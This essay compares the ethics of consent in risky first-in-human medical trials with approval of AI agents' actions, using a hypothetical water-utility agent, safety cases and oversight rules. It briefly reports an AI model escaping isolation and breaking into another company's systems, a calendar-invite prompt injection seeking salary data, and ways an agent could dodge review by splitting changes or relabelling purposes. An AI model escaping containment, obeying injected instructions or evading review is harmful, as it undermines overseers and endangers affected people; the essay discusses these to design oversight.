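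Unlike the Pennsylvania team, these researchers had no alarming animal deaths to conceal. The harm was largely unforeseen, but *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* (Mayor, 2006) reports that the trial's protocol mentioned a possible "cytokine burst", while the volunteers' information sheet described only a reaction like hives. The researchers had treated an uncertain risk as negligible because of tests that could not detect it.

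A more recent death raises the same problem. *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, summarises a case report on a girl under four who was the first person to receive CAP-002, a gene therapy from the American company Capsida. She had a rare developmental disorder and could not speak. In September 2025 she received about half the highest dose the company had tested in animals. She died about 65 hours later from brain swelling and leaking blood vessels.

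The virus in CAP-002 had an altered shell that let it cross from the blood into the brain, and the shell may have caused the damage. The first set of monkeys had received about twice the girl's dose and looked normal months later. Researchers then repeated the experiment with a higher dose and different preventive drugs. They examined the brains after three days and found swelling, and one monkey died. Because they had changed several conditions at once, they cannot tell which change exposed the danger. Capsida closed the trial, along with a Parkinson's trial that used the same shell and had not yet treated anyone.

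Sometimes the people running a trial do not know about a risk that others have already discovered. After Gelsinger's death, American researchers sent the authorities nearly 700 overdue reports of harm in gene-transfer trials, some about earlier deaths. The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026) describes a death in August 2025 and a statement that the treatment's developer, HuidaGene, issued a year later. Doctors elsewhere cannot warn their patients about a death they have not heard of. Likewise, if an AI supplier's agent damaged one customer's pumps, the supplier would have to tell its other customers before their managers could count as informed.

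### Safeguards that do not depend on foresight

Researchers can limit a harm without knowing what it will be. The European Medicines Agency revised its rules for first-in-human trials in 2017, after a trial in Rennes in which one participant died and five others went to hospital. Investigators had found fault with how the team ran the trial, but Research Professional News' *Guidance for early clinical trials changed following death* (2017) reports that the team had complied with the existing rules. The agency's *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials* emphasises defining what is uncertain about a medicine at each step and how researchers will handle the resulting risks.

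The starting dose should be low. The TGN1412 team set it at a small fraction of the highest dose that had not harmed monkeys, which assumes that monkeys and people respond alike. A more cautious method estimates the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people. Researchers should also treat one participant and wait before treating the next. All six men received TGN1412 within two hours, and the sixth got his infusion after the first had begun to react. A day's wait would probably have spared five of them. Waiting could not have saved the girl who received CAP-002, but no second child received the treatment.

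Stopping rules set in advance which results will halt a trial, so that researchers do not have to decide while they are hoping for success. The Pennsylvania protocol had good ones. Two moderate (Grade II) reactions would suspend the trial until the FDA and others accepted an explanation, and a single severe (Grade III) reaction would halt it. The FDA's letter lists moderate reactions in the second and third dose groups and severe ones in the fourth, fifth and sixth. Under the protocol, the trial should have stopped well before Gelsinger received his dose, even though nobody had predicted how he would die. The trial might then have resumed, because the FDA responded to one severe reaction by having the team add another participant at that dose.

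Gradual exposure works best when harm grows gradually. The Scientist's *Investigators ponder what went wrong* quotes Mark Batshaw, one of the trial's leaders, as saying that Gelsinger's reaction "was like falling off a cliff". The team had felt reassured because signs of liver damage did not seem to increase with the dose. This account is hard to reconcile with the FDA's list, but a dangerous threshold can exist even when earlier results are perfect.

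A short run of good results is also weak evidence of safety. If each participant independently has a probability *p* of a fatal reaction, the chance that *n* participants all survive is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives a rough upper limit for *p*. Seventeen people had survived the vector before Gelsinger, so even if they had all received his dose, the risk of death could have been as high as 16%. Only one had, and one survivor is compatible with almost any risk.

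Some harms also take longer to appear than researchers wait. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, caused no sign of liver damage in 43 patients who took it for two or four weeks. In the thirteenth week of a later trial, one patient's liver began to fail. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more became severely ill afterwards. Five of them died, and the other two needed liver transplants.

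### Whether anyone can consent to the unknown

Consent is supposed to require information about material risks, but nobody can disclose a material risk that nobody has imagined. The possibility of such risks does not by itself invalidate consent to a first-in-human trial. Long-established treatments can also have undiscovered dangers, so by the same reasoning no patient would ever have validly consented to anything.

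A better view is that people can consent to uncertainty itself, as long as they know how much there is. Millum and Bromwich's theory allows this. After the TGN1412 trial, a working group of Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences recommended telling participants the degree of uncertainty as well as the level of risk. Wilson reached a similar conclusion about tests on animals.

Researchers can give participants useful evidence about the extent of the unknown, although critics could fairly object that nobody can measure it and that people learn to skip the warning "there may be unforeseen risks." Researchers can say how many people have taken the drug and for how long, how much it differs from older drugs, and whether animal tests have predicted the effects of similar ones. The volunteers in London could have learned that nobody had taken TGN1412 before, that it belonged to a new class of drugs,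 and that monkeys might be a poor guide to its effects.

It also helps to know how bad the worst outcome could be. Gelsinger could put a rough limit on what he was risking, which was his own life. That limit was imperfect because the vector might also affect other people or future children, so the FDA had asked the team to tell participants not to donate blood, sperm or eggs. Wilson confirmed in writing that the instruction was in the form, but it never was. When participants know the limit of the possible harm, they may reasonably accept not knowing what the harm will be. It is harder to see what people would be agreeing to if the possible harm had no limit. The philosopher Julian Savulescu thinks Gelsinger's trial was wrong mainly because the risk was unreasonable, however well the team had explained it.

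### Predicting a more intelligent agent

The behaviour of a highly capable AI agent may be harder to foresee than the effects of a drug. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its goals. Anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than anyone. Informed approval usually requires people to know what they are permitting, so this argument seems to rule it out for such a system's actions.

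The proof covers only a person who works out the system's decisions unaided. A manager who has received an honest plan can predict the next step by reading it. Approval also depends more on outcomes than on individual steps, and Yampolskiy notes that the developers of chess programs could not predict each move but could predict that the program would try to win. He also discusses objections from Nick Bostrom, who thought that people might predict much of what superintelligent systems would do from the values their makers gave them, and Michael Nielsen, who argued that the laws of physics at least exclude some possibilities. Yampolskiy concedes that people can make some predictions about AI systems and should use those predictions to build safer systems. He concludes that no AI system can be completely safe, which is also true of drugs.

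His argument is more troubling when applied to side effects. If you know that a program will win at chess, you know how the game will end, and little can happen outside the board. But a manager who knows that an agent will cut the energy bill still knows almost nothing about what else it may change. Yampolskiy points out that there are countless ways to reach any goal and that most have bad side effects, so the manager could be right about the outcome the agent is pursuing and still face many harms they never imagined.

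In the TGN1412 trial, nobody knew how the antibody would behave in people. A more capable AI agent, however, might foresee a harm that no person has thought of. If the agent doesn't mention it, the agent is withholding a risk that its manager hasn't imagined. The company would need to ask the agent to list possible harms, including those it thinks unlikely. The TGN1412 protocol contained a warning of this kind, but the volunteers got a milder version.

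### Treating new technology as an experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel accepts that people cannot foresee all the effects of a new technology, and proposes treating its introduction as an experiment on society. In his 2016 paper *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, he calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with it to assess its risks and benefits easily. He lists 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment, including that the people running it have no other reasonable way to learn what they need to know. They should also contain the risks, expand gradually, monitor the results and be willing to stop. They should avoid getting locked into the technology, and be able to reverse any harm or compensate for it.

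One objection is that almost any new product counts as an experiment, so a company could use the label to excuse failures it should have prevented. Van de Poel's conditions answer this if the company has to meet them, since a careless launch would fail several. A harder objection is that a technology becomes more difficult to remove as it spreads, and serious harms may not appear until it has spread widely. The water company might find after three years that its staff no longer remember how to run the old software. Van de Poel has a condition about this kind of lock-in, but meeting it could mean paying for two systems indefinitely.

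Some technologies do not allow a limited first trial. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy repeats a warning that people may have several chances to learn to control weaker AI systems but only one with a self-improving superintelligence. If that is right, the weaker systems would be too different from the superintelligence for trials of them to show whether it is safe.

### Installing the rewrite in stages

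Pumping stations are easier to experiment on. The water company could ask its agent to split the request into five smaller ones for the manager to approve separately.

| Stage | People exposed | Minimum wait | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new software runs beside the old at one station but controls nothing | None | 1 month | Commands that engineers can see are wrong |
| It controls one station | 5,000 | 1 month | Faults that affect a single station |
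| It controls four connected stations | 20,000 | 3 months | Faults that spread between stations |
| It controls 12 stations | 60,000 | 6 months, including the summer peak | Slow wear, and trouble under heavy demand |
| It controls 36 stations | 180,000 | Staff keep monitoring | Faults that appear only on a large scale |

The company should set the stopping rules before the first stage. For example, any interruption of supply could end the trial, and two unexplained drops in pressure could suspend it until engineers understand them. The measurements should come from gauges the agent cannot alter. Nobody who would gain from the energy saving should be able to waive a rule. The agent should not be able to dismiss a reading as unimportant, as Gelsinger's doctors did with his ammonia level.

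Before each stage, the agent would update its request with everything that had gone wrong so far, at this company and at the supplier's other customers. It would separate the risks it has good evidence for from those whose probability it is guessing. It would also show how much is still unknown by including details such as how long the software has run, how much it differs from earlier versions, and which combinations of stations nobody has tried.

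These stages would do more to limit the damage than to prove the software safe. To show with 95% confidence that a station has less than a 1% chance of failing in any month, the company would need about 300 station-months without a failure. That would take 40 stations more than seven months, and the calculation assumes that stations fail independently, which stations running copies of the same software would not. The company should therefore not treat one month without a failure at one station as confirmation of the agent's estimate.

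The risk could also rise sharply somewhere between 12 stations and 36, so the last stage permanently leaves the hospital's station and three others on the old software. If all the stations use the same amount of energy, this reduces the saving from 8% to 7.2%. Staff also keep practising with the old software, and an unforeseen fault is less likely to cut off everyone's water.

The laboratory director could try the new training method on a small model first, keep it away from the internet and delete it afterwards. This would limit the harm from the small model, but the change in goals might appear only in a larger one. Even if the change appeared in the small model, the director could miss it if nobody knew what to look for or when. Capsida's researchers may have missed swelling in their first monkeys for the same reason.

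## Why consent does not make every risk acceptable

Under the main codes of research ethics, a volunteer's consent is not enough for a trial to go ahead, even if the volunteer knows that the trial is dangerous and understands how little researchers know about it. Independent reviewers must also judge that the risks are acceptable before researchers ask anybody to take part.

### What the research codes require

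*The Nuremberg Code* comes from the 1947 judgment of American judges on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Its first and most famous point makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential", but most of the other nine concern the experiment itself. Researchers must base it on animal tests, avoid all unnecessary suffering, and guard against even remote chances of injury or death. The risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. Even if the subjects consent, researchers must not run an experiment when they have reason beforehand to expect that it will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," when they are also subjects.

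The Code left researchers to judge the risks of their own experiments. The World Medical Association, a federation of doctors' organisations, later addressed this in the *Declaration of Helsinki*, last revised in 2024. The Declaration requires an ethics committee to approve a study before it begins, and the committee must be able to resist pressure from the researcher and the sponsor. The importance of the study's objective must outweigh the risks and burdens to participants. Researchers also remain responsible for protecting participants who have consented.

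The main American rules, the Common Rule, appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Subtitle A* (2020). An institutional review board (IRB), the American kind of ethics committee, may approve a study only if it meets every requirement on a list. Researchers must minimise the risks, for example by using procedures that patients are already having where possible. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge sought. Informed consent is a separate requirement, so it cannot make up for an unreasonable risk. A university's managers can turn down a study that the IRB has approved, but they cannot approve one that it hasn't. The IRB can halt a study after unexpected serious harm.

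Emanuel, Wendler and Grady (2000), in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?*, called consent "neither necessary nor sufficient" for ethical research. Doctors sometimes have good reason to study treatments for young children or unconscious patients, who cannot consent, so consent is not always necessary. They listed seven requirements for ethical research: value, scientific validity, fair selection of participants, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, independent review, informed consent, and respect for enrolled participants. Researchers and reviewers can settle the first five before anyone meets a participant.

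### Two ways to judge a trial

Ethics committees have often judged risk by intuition. Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, objected that committees relying on intuition alone ignore relevant data and may misjudge the dangers participants face. Two rival methods, Charles Weijer and Paul Miller's component analysis and David Wendler and Franklin Miller's net-risks test, assess each procedure separately. *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* recommends both methods because a committee that weighs a whole trial at once can overlook risks that bring participants no benefit.

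In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 liver patients, half get the standard drug and half get a new one. Everyone also has a biopsy purely for research, in which a doctor removes a small piece of the liver.

| Procedure | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients | Deaths caused per 1,000 patients | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drug | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| New drug (best estimate) | 70 | 22 | 48 |
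| Research biopsy | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A committee looking at the whole trial might notice that the new drug and the biopsy together save 47 lives per 1,000 compared with no treatment. It would then approve the biopsy along with the drug, because the drug's benefits hide the biopsy's risk.

Component analysis does not let the benefits of one procedure justify the risks of another. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* sets out the steps, which begin with separating procedures that may directly benefit participants from those that serve only the research. The drugs may benefit participants, so the committee asks whether experts honestly disagree about which is better (clinical equipoise), whether the treatment is consistent with competent care, and whether its risks are reasonable given the possible benefits. If specialists are divided over estimates as close as 50 and 48, the comparison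 can pass. The biopsy benefits no participant, so the committee must decide whether the researchers have minimised its risk and whether the knowledge is worth one expected death. If a harmless scan would answer the question nearly as well, the biopsy should fail.

The net-risks test compares each procedure with the best available alternative, including doing nothing. The new drug saves two fewer lives per 1,000 than the standard drug, so it carries a net risk of 2 in 1,000. The biopsy adds 1 in 1,000. Participants on the new drug therefore face a net risk of 3 in 1,000 and the others face 1 in 1,000, for two expected deaths in the whole trial. The committee must decide whether that risk is low enough and whether the knowledge from the trial justifies it. Replacing the biopsy with the scan would halve the expected deaths.

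The two methods give the same result for the biopsy but different results for the new drug. Component analysis allows the drug because experts don't know which drug is better, while the net-risks test requires a justification because the best estimate for the new drug is slightly worse. Wendler and Miller thought the line between therapeutic and non-therapeutic procedures was unclear, and a research biopsy, for example, might reveal a treatable cancer. *Refuting the net risks test* (Weijer, 2007) defended component analysis against Wendler and Miller. In this trial, the gap of 2 in 1,000 is probably smaller than the error in the estimates, so it would be odd to give it much weight. If the estimates were 50 and 20, experts would hardly be in equipoise and the new drug would be unacceptable under both methods.

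In ordinary care, a doctor should not offer the biopsy. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* explains that clinicians consider any net risk inappropriate, whereas research may impose a small one because its purpose is to produce knowledge. A participant's willingness does not make the risk more acceptable under either approach, so consent cannot justify a needless biopsy.

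### Why adults may not accept any risk they like

Adults are allowed to climb Everest, although some die doing it. John Stuart Mill held that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to restrict their freedom, which seems to leave a research ethics committee little right to stop an informed volunteer. In *Research ethics committees and paternalism*, Edwards, Kirchin and Huxtable (2004) argued that competent people are best placed to judge which risks are reasonable for them. In their view, committees should check that consent is valid and protect people who cannot decide for themselves, but should not reject a study merely because it is dangerous. The bioethicist David Shaw has also defended a right to take part in high-risk research.

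*The Ethics of Sham Surgery in Parkinson's Disease* describes two replies. Garrard and Dawson argued that a panel assembled for the purpose can understand a trial better than an individual patient can. Foster thought patients were inadequately protected if they alone had to understand the trial, since they might know nothing about research methods or surgery. Both arguments are right about the medical facts. But the panel does not know how much a particular volunteer wants to help other patients, and Edwards and her colleagues could say that this makes a risk reasonable for one person and foolish for another.

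Miller and Wertheimer (2007), in *Facing Up to Paternalism in Research Ethics*, accepted that research regulation is paternalistic and defended much of it as soft paternalism, which protects people from choices they have not really understood. Suppose 100 people want to join a dangerous trial, and 70 of them would refuse if they understood it. If researchers cannot tell who these 70 are, banning the trial protects them but also keeps out the 30 who would still join. The comprehension studies make such numbers plausible.

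This defence suits large trials better than small ones. The Pennsylvania team could have spent a day with each of its 18 participants and excluded anyone who did not understand. The 2018 paper *Reconsidering paternalism in clinical research* therefore also defends hard paternalism, which protects even informed people from imprudent choices. Its argument is based on fairness. One way to put this is that freedom to accept any risk mostly benefits people who choose well and harms people who choose badly. That is a reason to limit trials, but it would also be a reason to limit climbing on Everest.

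Exploitation is a separate worry because a volunteer can be exploited even when they fully understand the deal. Someone who urgently needs $2,000 may accept a risk that the sponsor could have halved for $50. Edwards and her colleagues accepted that committees might protect competent people who are vulnerable to such payments, but doubted that committees had established their authority to do so. Banning the study could spare the volunteer the risk but also deprive them of the money, so a committee would usually do better to require the sponsor to spend the $50 on reducing the risk.

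A dangerous trial can also harm other research. After Jesse Gelsinger's death, the FDA suspended every trial at the institute that had treated him, and his consent could not cover the patients and researchers in those other trials. Stopping a trial to protect public trust in research isn't paternalistic, because it serves people other than the volunteer. But public trust alone gives no reason to stop a harmful trial that the public will never hear about.

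The best reason to limit risk even when volunteers consent is that a researcher, unlike a mountaineer, imposes the risk on somebody else. Consent removes the volunteer's complaint, but it does not give the researcher a good reason to go ahead. Suppose a volunteer offers to accept a 10% chance of death in a study of whether two brands of eye drops sting equally. A decent researcher would refuse, and this would not violate the volunteer's freedom, because nobody is entitled to another person's help in taking a risk. This reason also fits the codes, which are mostly lists of duties for researchers.

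Studies with important goals are harder to judge. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, a 2026 paper on trials that deliberately infect volunteers, cites Robert Steel's view that even a study with a very unfavourable balance of risks can treat participants acceptably, provided its goals and its way of choosing participants are sensitive enough to their values. By this standard, Gelsinger's wish to help sick babies should count for something. But the charge of paternalism applies only to the requirement that risks be reasonable, not to the requirement that researchers minimise them. A safer trial that obeyed its stopping rule could have helped sick babies just as much, and volunteers lose no worthwhile freedom when researchers remove a pointless danger.

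### Expected harm in the Gelsinger case

Savulescu similarly concluded from Gelsinger's death that ethics committees could give too much weight to informed consent and too little to minimising harm. He thought their first responsibility was to ensure that the expected harm was reasonable. Expected harm is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Gelsinger had a manageable disease and almost nothing to gain, so even a small chance of death was a large expected loss.

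The researchers' preference for adults over dying newborns shows how concern for consent can increase expected harm. Suppose the vector had a 2% chance of killing anyone who received it. An adult with 50 years left would lose an average of one year, while a newborn with five years left would lose about five weeks, so the people best able to consent would lose ten times as much. A critic could reply that the newborns would not have chosen the risk, though parents and doctors do choose risky treatments for dying children.

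An ethics committee can judge expected harm only from what it knows. If it relies on the researcher's reports, it can be misled in the same way as a participant, as Wilson's assurance to the university's ethics board about the earlier participants shows.

### Disclosure in place of evidence

Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, warn that hospitals may use consent to excuse AI tools that don't work well enough. They compare a chatbot that screens patients for depression with software that searches medical records and sends alerts about signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient can decline to talk to the chatbot, so consent may be appropriate. Neither patients nor doctors can usually opt out of the sepsis alerts, which are part of how the hospital runs, like its rules for sterile operating rooms. Telling patients about the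 alerts does not lower the accuracy standard the software has to meet.

A hospital should establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair before deciding whether to ask for consent. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen suggested that a doctor's duty to disclose the use of AI is probably strongest when the doctor has no good reason to believe its recommendation. Spector-Bagdady and London agree that a reasonable patient would want to know this. But if a doctor has credible reason to think the tool is faulty, asking the patient's permission does not make it acceptable to use.

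Research codes allow experimental treatments to be tested on incomplete evidence, as long as the evidence suits the stage of testing. Animal results and a low dose may justify treating one volunteer, but not everyone with the disease. A hospital misuses consent when it offers an untested tool as ordinary care and relies on a sentence in the consent form to make up for the missing evidence.

An AI agent's request for approval could do the same. Suppose the water company's agent writes, "This software has not been tested under summer demand." The warning is honest and material, but the manager might click "approve" anyway, and the supplier could later argue that the company had accepted the risk. By then, the company should already have asked why anyone was proposing to run the software at 40 stations without that test.

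### When the developer is also the reviewer

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as comprehensive, structured and evidence-based arguments about risk. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that no reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models should continue without structured safety documents. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes a rigorous argument harder to complete.

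OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company takes a model through three stages, which are research in isolation, use by its own staff, and public release. A model must pass a review of its behaviour and safeguards before moving to the next stage. The process resembles a clinical trial and rightly puts the judgment about risk before the customer's approval, but the company is reviewing a product it wants to sell.

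| | Trial under the Common Rule | New OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who argues that the risk is acceptable? | The researchers | OpenAI's staff |
| Who reviews the argument? | An IRB with at least one member from outside the institution | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders |
| Can managers overrule the reviewers? | They can reject an approved study but cannot approve one that the IRB has not | They can approve or reject the group's recommendations, under the oversight of a board committee |
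| Who can stop the work? | The IRB | OpenAI's managers, and the board committee for releases |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gives the company's leaders the power described in the third row. IRBs aren't fully independent either. Many belong to the universities whose research they review, and the University of Pennsylvania had a financial interest in Gelsinger's trial. But a university's managers can't overrule an IRB's refusal, whereas the Safety Advisory Group only advises OpenAI's leaders.

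The board committee has more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee can halt model releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested delays twice. These requests are some evidence that its oversight is real, but they don't show how many delays were warranted.

Outsiders can also find mistakes that a company's own staff miss. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation during a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then added further barriers and now has teams of its strongest models try to break through them, according to 日本時事新聞. It also has outsiders test its most capable models. In November it began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its work from inside. OpenAI's *Our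 first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such assessors can tell the public that a safety case is weak, but to match an IRB they would also need the power to keep the model from going to the next stage.

OpenAI has backed two California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays would still have a reason to be lenient, so it matters who appoints the auditor.

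### Reviewing the rewrite before approval

A good safety case for the water company's agent would not show that the agent's rewrite is safe. FDA approval does not mean that a drug suits a particular patient, and a supplier cannot anticipate every pumping network. The company therefore needs to review any serious action itself, even if the supplier has already reviewed the agent.

Suppose the company sets up a panel with an engineer from another utility, a public health official and a member of its own staff who will not gain from the energy saving. The agent sends the panel its proposal before asking the manager to approve it. The company spends $5 million a year on energy, so an 8% saving is worth $400,000 a year. If a day-long supply failure would do $20 million of harm, a 1% chance of one has an expected cost of $200,000. The saving exceeds that cost in the first year alone, so the panel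 might call the risk reasonable.

It should still reject the proposal, because the agent has not minimised the risk. Starting at one station would expose far fewer people, and the company would lose only some of the first year's saving. A manager comparing $400,000 with $200,000 could easily approve the more dangerous version, even with a perfect understanding of both figures.

The panel can also judge each part of the proposal separately, as a committee would with the biopsy. Suppose 0.3 percentage points of the 1% risk come from a feature that sends live data to the agent's supplier and saves the company nothing. Under component analysis, the energy saving could not justify this feature. Under the net-risks test, the panel would also compare the rewrite with the cheaper electricity contract, which saves nearly as much money and cannot cut off anyone's water. The small additional saving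 may not justify even the remaining 0.7% risk.

If the panel accepts a revised plan, the manager can still refuse it, just as a university can turn down a study its IRB has approved. The manager may know that half the maintenance staff are about to retire, or that the council has promised residents no more experiments. But if the panel refuses a plan, the manager cannot overrule it by offering to accept the risk, most of which would fall on other people.

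Two checks can be weaker than they look if each reviewer relies on the other. The panel may pass a doubtful plan because the manager will see it next, and the manager may then approve it because the panel has. The company can reduce this danger by giving them different questions. The panel decides whether the risk is as low as reasonably possible and whether the benefit justifies it, while the manager decides whether the company wants the result. The panel should also finish before the manager answers, so that it cannot treat the manager's enthusiasm as evidence of safety.

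Reviewing every request this way would be too slow. The Common Rule has a faster procedure for minor changes and some minimal-risk research. One experienced reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can reject it. Similarly, the water company could let one engineer approve routine changes and send doubtful ones to the panel. Someone other than the agent would have to define "routine". Otherwise, the agent could avoid review by splitting a dangerous change into many small ones.

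The laboratory's panel would find the new training method harder to review, since its members would know no more than the director about the predicted change in the model's goals. They could not honestly judge the risk reasonable if they had no idea what it was. They could still check whether the laboratory had taken the available precautions, such as a trial on a small model.

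## How consent has been written into AI agents so far

Computer scientists have proposed ways for software to represent consent and check whether an agent has kept to it. Regulators and AI companies have published rules about when people must be able to stop an agent and when the agent must ask before acting. Much of this work deals with the same elements as medical consent, though most of it does not set out to copy medicine.

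### Conditions for valid consent

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) argued that an AI agent needs valid consent to use its autonomy responsibly. For example, an agent that posts a photo of its user with her friends should have the friends' consent as well as hers. Software makers mostly followed notice and choice, under which a company discloses what it will do with people's data and asks them to agree. Singh thought this achieved little because the terms are complicated and not negotiable, so people accept whatever they are shown.

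Singh listed nine criteria for valid consent. The person must communicate it, and must not be coerced, misled or dominated by whoever is asking. They must be mentally fit, intend to consent, pay attention and meet any legal conditions, such as a minimum age. Their beliefs must also be "true and complete", which is far stricter than medical law and a standard hardly any patient would meet. Attention is a useful addition to the usual medical list, because a manager with twenty requests to review may be able to understand a proposal and still not read it. Singh was setting out a research programme, and did not explain how an agent could tell whether someone met these criteria.

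### Consent as a data structure

*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) turns part of this programme into a formal model. It represents each act of consent as five items, and changing any of them creates a new consent. Its example is a dispute over Facebook's Tag Suggestions, a feature that identified people in photos and allegedly stored data about their faces without the consent Illinois law requires.

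| Item | Facebook | The water company |
|---|---|---|
| Giver | The user | The company |
| Receiver | Facebook | The agent |
| Action | Scan an uploaded photo | Replace the control software at 40 stations |
| Stated goal | Suggest a tag | Cut energy use by 8% |
| Agreed terms | Permission ends if the user deletes the account, and Facebook must suggest a tag after scanning | Permission ends on 1 June, and the agent must achieve the saving without lowering the night pressure |

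Under the model, an agent needs consent to use anything that belongs to someone else, and that consent covers only the agreed action. A user who let Facebook scan a photo had not agreed to let it store data about their face, just as Mohr's consent to surgery on one ear did not cover surgery on the other.

Consent becomes active once both sides agree on the terms. It ends when the receiver honours or violates those terms, when the permission expires unused, or when either side withdraws. Either side can withdraw only by communicating it, for instance by changing a setting. Consent expires only if the terms include an expiry date, so the water company would need to include one. Otherwise, an approval given in January could still permit an installation during the summer peak.

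Apeiron and colleagues worked through nine versions of the Facebook case on paper, and the model classified each one as they intended. They have not yet tested the model in a working system or with users, so it is unclear whether people could negotiate such terms in practice.

The model is also stricter than medicine about results. A surgeon whose operation fails to cure the patient has not exceeded the patient's consent. Under the model, however, Facebook violates consent if it scans a photo but never suggests a tag. The water company's agent would violate the manager's consent by saving 5% instead of 8%, even if it installed exactly the software the manager approved.

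A bigger problem is that none of the five items is a risk. The manager could add a term forbidding any interruption to the water supply, but that would only classify a failure as a violation after it happened. The manager still wouldn't know beforehand that the chance of a failure was 1%. The model also lets an agent state a goal that differs from its real one, and it checks the agent's conduct only against the stated goal.

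### Recording what the agent did

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a protocol for recording an agent's conduct so that it can be checked. Kadaboina had previously built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user had accepted. At least half of the users spent under four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records could prove that they had clicked but not that they had understood the terms.

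*Anumati* applies when one AI agent uses another agent's services. It distinguishes proof of acceptance from proof of adherence. Proof of acceptance is a dated record that somebody agreed to the terms. Proof of adherence is a record, made at each action, of which term the agent checked and why it went ahead or stopped. Before using a service, the agent must mark whether it understands each clause and whether it disputes it. It cannot use any function governed by a clause it disputes.

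In a demonstration, a marketing agent accepted a data service's ban on combining customer data for behavioural profiling. When the agent then requested an analysis for that purpose, the protocol blocked the request, but it allowed a second one for statistical analysis. The agent must also consent again if its underlying model, tools or instructions change, because the new version may interpret the terms differently. Doctors similarly reassess patients whose condition changes, although the patient is still the same person.

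Here an AI agent gives the consent, and its human principal may never see the terms. Kadaboina treats the agent's clause-by-clause reading as verified understanding, but this relies on the agent's own report, which may be little better evidence than a patient's yes to "Do you understand?" The demonstration has a similar weakness, because the blocked request openly gave its purpose as behavioural profiling. An agent that called the same work statistical analysis might not have been blocked.

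Such records could still be useful to the water company. If its agent had to cite a term of its approval before each change, an auditor could see which term it relied on when it lowered the night pressure.

### What "Allow this action?" leaves out

Accurate records do not help a manager who could not see what they were permitting. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to use other software. They object to the bare question "Allow this action?" because it does not show people what authority they are giving the agent.

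In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One of the calendar invitations contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant can reach the user's payroll and email systems, so a stranger can use that access just by writing an invitation. A well-designed system would refuse to look up the salary or send the email, even if it did not recognise the attack, because the user had authorised only reading the calendar and the requests came from an untrusted source. The user could then review the refusal.

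Surapani and colleagues recommend that a request for approval show the operation, the system it affects, the data involved, the sources that influenced the agent, and the limits of its authority. The person should be able to approve the action once, narrow it, edit it or refuse. The system should ask only about consequential actions, so that people don't approve requests mechanically.

This would help the water company's manager notice that the agent wanted to switch off an alarm because of something in a supplier's email. But the list describes the permission better than the danger, since it leaves out the chance of a supply failure. It also offers different answers to one proposal rather than different ways to reach the goal, so the manager could limit the rewrite to a single station but would not learn about the cheaper electricity contract.

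Surapani and colleagues also rated three ways of setting up agents against seven requirements. None ensured that an agent delegating part of a task would pass on only part of its authority, or limited how much an agent could learn by combining information it was allowed to see. Judge Robinson's "cluster of risks" raises a similar difficulty, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something the person would refuse. The software passes along a credential showing that the agent may use a tool, but no description of the task the person wanted.

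### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*. A further passage, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to override or stop the system.

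These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Annex III includes safety components in water supply, so the earlier date might apply to the pumping agent.

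Article 14 mostly gives people the power to intervene, not a right to be asked first. Under a similar rule in medicine, a patient could halt an operation, but the surgeon would not need permission to begin. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control.

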